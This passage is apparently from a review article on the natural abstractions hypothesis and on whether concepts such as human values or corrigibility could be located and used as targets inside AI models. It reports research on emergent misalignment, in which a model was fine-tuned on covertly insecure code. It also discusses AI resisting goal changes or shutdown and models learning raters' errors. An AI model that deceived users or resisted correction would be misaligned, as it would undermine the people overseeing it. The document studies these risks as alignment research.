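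Soto asked why this was not a threat to retargeting, since an AI might develop a goal about tiny molecular patterns and its concepts might shift to track them. Wentworth replied that the AIs worth worrying about are general. In a game where players learn the winning condition only near the end, a good player spends the early turns gathering resources and information that would be useful for many possible conditions. An agent with goals of this kind benefits from learning many concepts and picking up new ones quickly. Wentworth argued that people can do this, so they could understand the AI's molecular patterns once they paid attention to them, and the AI could likewise pick up any natural abstraction it needed.

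Soto found this reasonable and guessed that the dependence on the observer would not be an obstacle in practice, but wanted more quantitative arguments. An AI that is able to learn a concept also may not have learned it yet, and engineers can aim a search only at something that is in the network when they look. Wentworth expected, though, that a capable AI would already be tracking the most broadly relevant abstractions, including most general properties of humans.

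It is hard to judge which human concepts this would cover, because the theory's examples come from a narrow range. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, published in June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate is about such concepts. The post proposes a standard list of concepts for testing the mathematics, much as programmers run new code through a fixed set of tests. The list begins with balls, oranges and an enclosed gas, includes both dogs in general and one particular dog, and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

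One commenter suggested adding chairs and doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats vary a lot physically, but they are all things one person can sit on. If that is what makes them chairs, the concept depends on the human body, and an AI would need to know about people to form it. This is not a major obstacle for an AI trained on human text, but it makes chairs quite different from the gas, where physics alone determines the right variables.

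Mathematical concepts are another gap. Wentworth told AXRP in 2022 that ideas such as "group" are clearly natural, but that the framework did not handle them at all because it relies on probabilities. Wentworth expected it to extend to them eventually. *A Test Suite for Concepts* also sets aside mathematical concepts, along with verbs and adjectives.

### What the theory has yet to supply

Chan and colleagues' most important criticism, for someone who wants to edit a network, is that the theory describes what information a mind has but not how the mind stores it. They give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone trying to read it. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that nobody can find. Wentworth agreed entirely and said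 this had been the main focus of the previous month's work.

They also objected that the results depend on how someone divides the world into variables. In the example with bits, one could divide the same three facts into *S* and (*A*, *B*). The two parts then have nothing in common, and *S* is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics supplies the right division, because things interact only with what is near them, and no sensible observer would mix distant patches of space. The critics were not convinced, because physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which does mix distant patches.

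In 2023, some of the central claims had not been proved: that minds under selection converge on the same abstractions, that abstractions form a discrete set rather than a continuum, and that the summaries are small. Wentworth conceded most of this and admitted he had been "a bit overexcited" when he described the last claim as basically proven. Chan and colleagues also worried that nobody had run major experiments, although Wentworth regards the hypothesis as an empirical claim and had hoped in 2021 to test it soon. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the hypothesis full-time.

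John Wentworth's update for 2025 describes natural latents as a major foothold and lists what is still missing. Some of the open problems concern the world:

- Natural latents constrain what information an abstraction carries, but say much less about which ways of representing it are natural.
- They may pick out the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the pressure and volume of a gas, but not the law that relates them.
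- Given a high-level summary, nobody knows in general how to generate a realistic sample of the small-scale detail beneath it.
- Technical diagrams nearly always consist of parts joined by lines, as circuit diagrams do, and Wentworth does not know whether this format suits every natural abstraction.

One commenter's answer to the last problem is that people draw diagrams only of things that are simple enough, because they cannot keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because the diagram would need a vast number of arrows. If the commenter is right, the format partly reflects the limits of human minds, and an AI without those limits might use concepts that no such diagram could capture.

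The other open problems concern minds, and the update describes this side as much less well understood. Wentworth would like to find general laws for how patterns in the training data end up inside a network, so that researchers could read a network's concepts without knowing beforehand which ones to look for. The update names some mathematical tools that might help, but says none yet addresses the core of the problem.

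## Could human values, or corrigibility, be found inside a model?

Human values take things like trees, people and happiness as inputs. Wentworth thinks these inputs are natural abstractions, but has said that this does not make "human values" a natural abstraction, and is agnostic about whether it is one. Wentworth guesses that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural. The human versions, though, may be natural only in an environment that consists mainly of human minds.

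The inputs to human values leave the values largely undetermined. Suppose outcomes differ only in whether a tree is healthy, whether its owner is happy and whether the neighbours have a view. That makes eight possible outcomes, which a person could rank from best to worst in 40,320 ways. Two people can share all three concepts and still disagree about whether to cut the tree down. Even if an AI has the right inputs, someone still has to find or supply the ranking.

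A reply to Wentworth distinguished two meanings of "human values are a natural abstraction." The first is that minds everywhere would form the concept, as they presumably would the concept of a sphere. The second is that any mind dealing with humans would form it, as it would the concept of the human body's shape. The reply called the first claim false and the second mostly true, and argued that the second is enough for retargeting. It also conceded that there may be several valid accounts of what one person values, and several ways to combine different people's values. The hope is that people use the word "values" consistently enough to leave only a few candidates.

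### Alignment by default

Wentworth later admitted that his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* blurred this distinction. The essay gives about a 10% chance that ordinary training would produce an aligned AI without any special method.

The essay starts from a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would contain everything there is to know about their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents those values. Concepts are easier to locate in neural networks, which often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple pattern across a few. Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. The essay gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world will represent human values simply.

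The analogy is the weak point of the argument because it makes it plausible that a good concept of humans includes information about their values, but not that this information forms one separate piece. Wentworth's largest source of doubt was how to think about the properties of natural abstractions.

In the essay's next step, people train the network further on data about what they want, which is only ever a stand-in for their values. Wentworth hoped the network would predict this data by using the concept of values it already had. For this to work, the data has to be good enough to point to values, but too noisy for the network to learn how people produced it. Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance of working, assuming the simple representation exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, which fits the overall figure of 10%. Wentworth roughly halved that figure for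 the long run, because the AI would have to align its successors and nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself.

### What people approve and what they value

Wentworth gave the main reason for pessimism in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). The AI will probably have suitable concepts, but rewarding it for good ratings is likely to select the wrong concept. The post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes the errors.

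Suppose raters approve whatever looks good to them, and looks are misleading in one case out of twenty. An AI that predicts approval from whether a result is good will be right 95% of the time, while one that predicts it from whether the result looks good will always be right, so training favours the second concept. If raters also press the wrong button at random 30% of the time, the two AIs' accuracies fall to 68% and 70%. This kind of noise, which the 2020 essay relied on, makes the difference harder to notice, but enough data will still reveal it.

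Retargeting avoids part of this problem, because it would not matter which concept the ratings favoured. But if engineers test candidate targets against human judgements, "looks good to people" will get a perfect score and "is good" will score slightly lower. They would need test cases where they know more than the raters did, or a theory for telling the two concepts apart without ratings. *Alignment By Default* had already warned that people might not recognise even a very simple representation of values, because nobody knows what type of mathematical object to look for.

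### Five possible targets

In 2022 Wentworth guessed that user intention and human mimicry would be easier than human values to express in an AI's internal language. One likely reason is that a model trained on human text constantly has to infer what people mean and predict what they will do next. The table adds an indirect target, what people would want on reflection.

| Target | Concept the AI would need | Why it might have it | How it could fail |
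|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | What people care about, and how much | It helps to predict their choices | People disagree, and approval is easily mistaken for value |
| User intention | What the person giving an instruction means | Instructions always leave gaps to fill | The user may want something harmful, or have no view on side effects |
| Human mimicry | What a human would do in the AI's place | It helps to predict human text | The AI copies human mistakes and limits |
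| Corrigibility | How to help without steering or resisting | It may have a simple core | It may be only a list of unrelated wishes |
| Wishes on reflection | What people would want after much more thought | It helps to predict how they change their minds | Nobody can check the answer |

On AXRP in May 2022, Wentworth gave the example of an AI that designs materials to show how much an instruction leaves out. Someone who asks it how to make a rare material doesn't want it to turn the whole Earth into solar panels for energy, but probably won't think to say so. Asking for a low impact on the world would not help much, because the AI would then make as little of the material as possible and try to stop people from building new industries around it.

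An AI aimed at what the user means would fill such gaps itself. One commenter argued in late 2022 that this means translating a short description from one world-model into another, which any advanced agent has to do all the time. Wentworth basically agreed that the concept is natural, but questioned how safe it would be as a target.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth favoured working on "ambitious value learning", or learning everything that people value, mainly to keep the hard problems in view. People who work on corrigibility can more easily fool themselves into thinking they have solved those problems. Wentworth was happy to accept other targets, and said it would be great if corrigibility turned out to be "actually a thing".

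### Does corrigibility have a core?

By the end of 2022, Wentworth no longer treated human values as the primary target for early superhuman AI, though they remained his long-term target. He now thought researchers should find out by experiment which targets an AI can easily express, and choose among those.

Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility until then because the lists of what it should include seemed like collections of unrelated properties. MIRI's researchers had also found that their attempts to define it conflicted with maximising expected utility. When he looked again, Wentworth thought they had merely tried a few hacks that didn't work, and that the one real barrier was "fully updated deference". An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn from it. Once it has learned all it can, that reason disappears. Wentworth thought this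 showed only that the researchers had given the AI the wrong type of goal.

Yudkowsky argued for a simple core to corrigibility. An AI that knew it might make mistakes in building another AI would want the new AI to behave well despite them. What it asked for might not depend on either AI's values, and aliens building an AI might ask for the same thing. A commenter called this argument circular, because if AIs would in fact align their creations in some other way, such as by teaching them values, there would be no examples from which to form the concept. Wentworth concluded only that corrigibility might be a natural concept, and did not adopt it as the target.

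Wentworth later proposed a more concrete candidate for corrigibility, based on how people pursue subgoals. A chef in a busy restaurant can stay out of the other chefs' way without knowing what each is working on. An AI that pursued the subgoals most agents share in this way, everywhere in the world, would be corrigible in general and might not need a final goal. If this works, corrigibility would have a simple mathematical form, which would make it easier to check that engineers had found the right concept.

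Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who posts as Raelifin, objected that the chefs accommodate one another because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that they might still be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. The objection seems right about kitchens, so the case for general corrigibility depends on how much the subgoals of unrelated agents overlap.

Harms still wants corrigibility to be the only target. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued for an AI that defers entirely to its operators, has no views about how the world should be and does not mind being shut down. Harms thinks any wider preferences would become distorted as the AI improved itself. Harms grants that the goal "whatever this person values" is easier to train than a long list of values, because the AI works out the details, but calls such indirect goals "fragile, and probably lethal in practice".

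Engineers might also add corrigibility to a target instead of finding it inside the AI. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without sacrificing anything. If it chooses actions based on that prediction, it gains nothing by working to prevent those changes. This would make a slightly wrong target much less dangerous. But the method works with predictions of reward, so engineers who retarget a search would first have to turn the AI's internal concept into something like a reward.

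### Would another kind of mind have these concepts?

Some people who accept natural abstractions for trees and electrons reject them for morality. One commenter expects there to be infinitely many valid moralities, with nothing in the environment to single one out. Another answered that natural abstractions might provide a set of possible norms, even if people have to choose among them. Retargeting only requires the model to contain those options, but someone then has to choose one. For example, after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may hold that two people were never married, while their neighbours hold that they were. An AI needs both concepts of marriage to predict all of them well, but we can't tell from its predictions which concept to use.

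A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* raised a different doubt, arguing that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds work, so they may not be natural concepts for an AI built differently. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2024. He thought human values and corrigibility both depend heavily on the mind that has them. He expected an AI to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, but perhaps no general notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and the AI may not experience effort.

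About a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI would not apply such concepts to itself as people do, but said it might still need them to predict people. Engineers could then use the concept as a target, as long as they did not expect the AI to care about it unprompted. Wentworth also suggested that if the idea about subgoals is right, corrigibility may not depend on the mind in this way.

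*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that an AI trained on the internet would learn concepts like fairness, betrayal and autonomy about as fuzzily as people do. So much of human conversation is about these concepts that a model could hardly predict it without them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that today's AIs have to understand helpfulness and honesty early in their development, which makes it more likely that such concepts will shape their motives.

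Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that models also connect different kinds of bad conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a single direction of internal activity from one misaligned version of a 14-billion-parameter model. Removing that direction from versions trained on other data suppressed their misbehaviour.

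This is good evidence that language models have a broad, editable representation related to bad conduct, but much weaker evidence that this representation could serve as a target. The direction might represent a type of character or what people usually call bad, and the results fit both. Making a model behave less badly in conversation also requires far less precision than ranking every outcome that a strong search might find.

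### From predicting people to serving them

A concept that predicts people well may fail once a search optimises for it. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter imagined an AI that models the world as quantum fields and is trained to predict a philosopher's moral judgements. It might model the philosopher, but it might instead track sound waves in one part of the room, or the memory of a computer that stores the philosopher's works. All three methods give the right answers during training. When the philosopher leaves the room, the AI can still maximise a quantity based on the sound waves there, but that quantity no longer has anything to do with morality.

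Another participant replied that engineers already test models on data held back from training, and that a company would have a strong financial incentive to fix a model that failed on new data. They also thought a person could always be present to supervise. But held-back data comes from situations where people could supply the answers, and the worry is about situations where nobody can. The example is extreme, since no real computer could run such a model. Natural abstractions are also a reason to expect the AI to model the philosopher instead.

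*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes a more ordinary version of the problem. An AI may well have concepts for the things people care about, but they could be very fuzzy, because training only has to make them as precise as its objective requires. An engineer who found the right concept could therefore still have a poor target.

### Is there one place to write a goal?

Even a perfect concept can't be used as a target if there is nowhere in the AI to insert it. Another commenter on the 2025 update argued that a mind's values are spread messily through its habits, principles and ways of settling conflicts. If so, giving a mind a precise new set of values might be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch.

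Someone replied that they could imagine having quite different goals, and that the plans they made for those goals were not much worse than their real ones. This suggests that planning ability is largely separate from goals, at least for short periods. An edit might make an AI start planning for different goals in the same way, and keep it doing so permanently.

The critic accepted this for about ten minutes of work, but not for a lifetime. They imagined someone editing a clever person to work on one hard problem in number theory, alone for fifty years on a well-stocked island. The person will eventually wonder why they are working on it. Removing their ability to ask such questions would also damage their mathematics, because they need to keep asking which subproblems are worth working on. The editor could plant false memories of a promised reward, but if they could make the promise that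 convincing, it might be simpler to offer a real one. Making the person fascinated by the problem might work if they were already close to it, but is hard if they have never come across it.

After thinking about such schemes for several hours, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about retargeting a mind at a well-defined research problem, if people could accept perhaps a tenth of its full effort. The critic thought human values would be a harder target, partly because the edit would have to keep working however much the AI developed afterwards.
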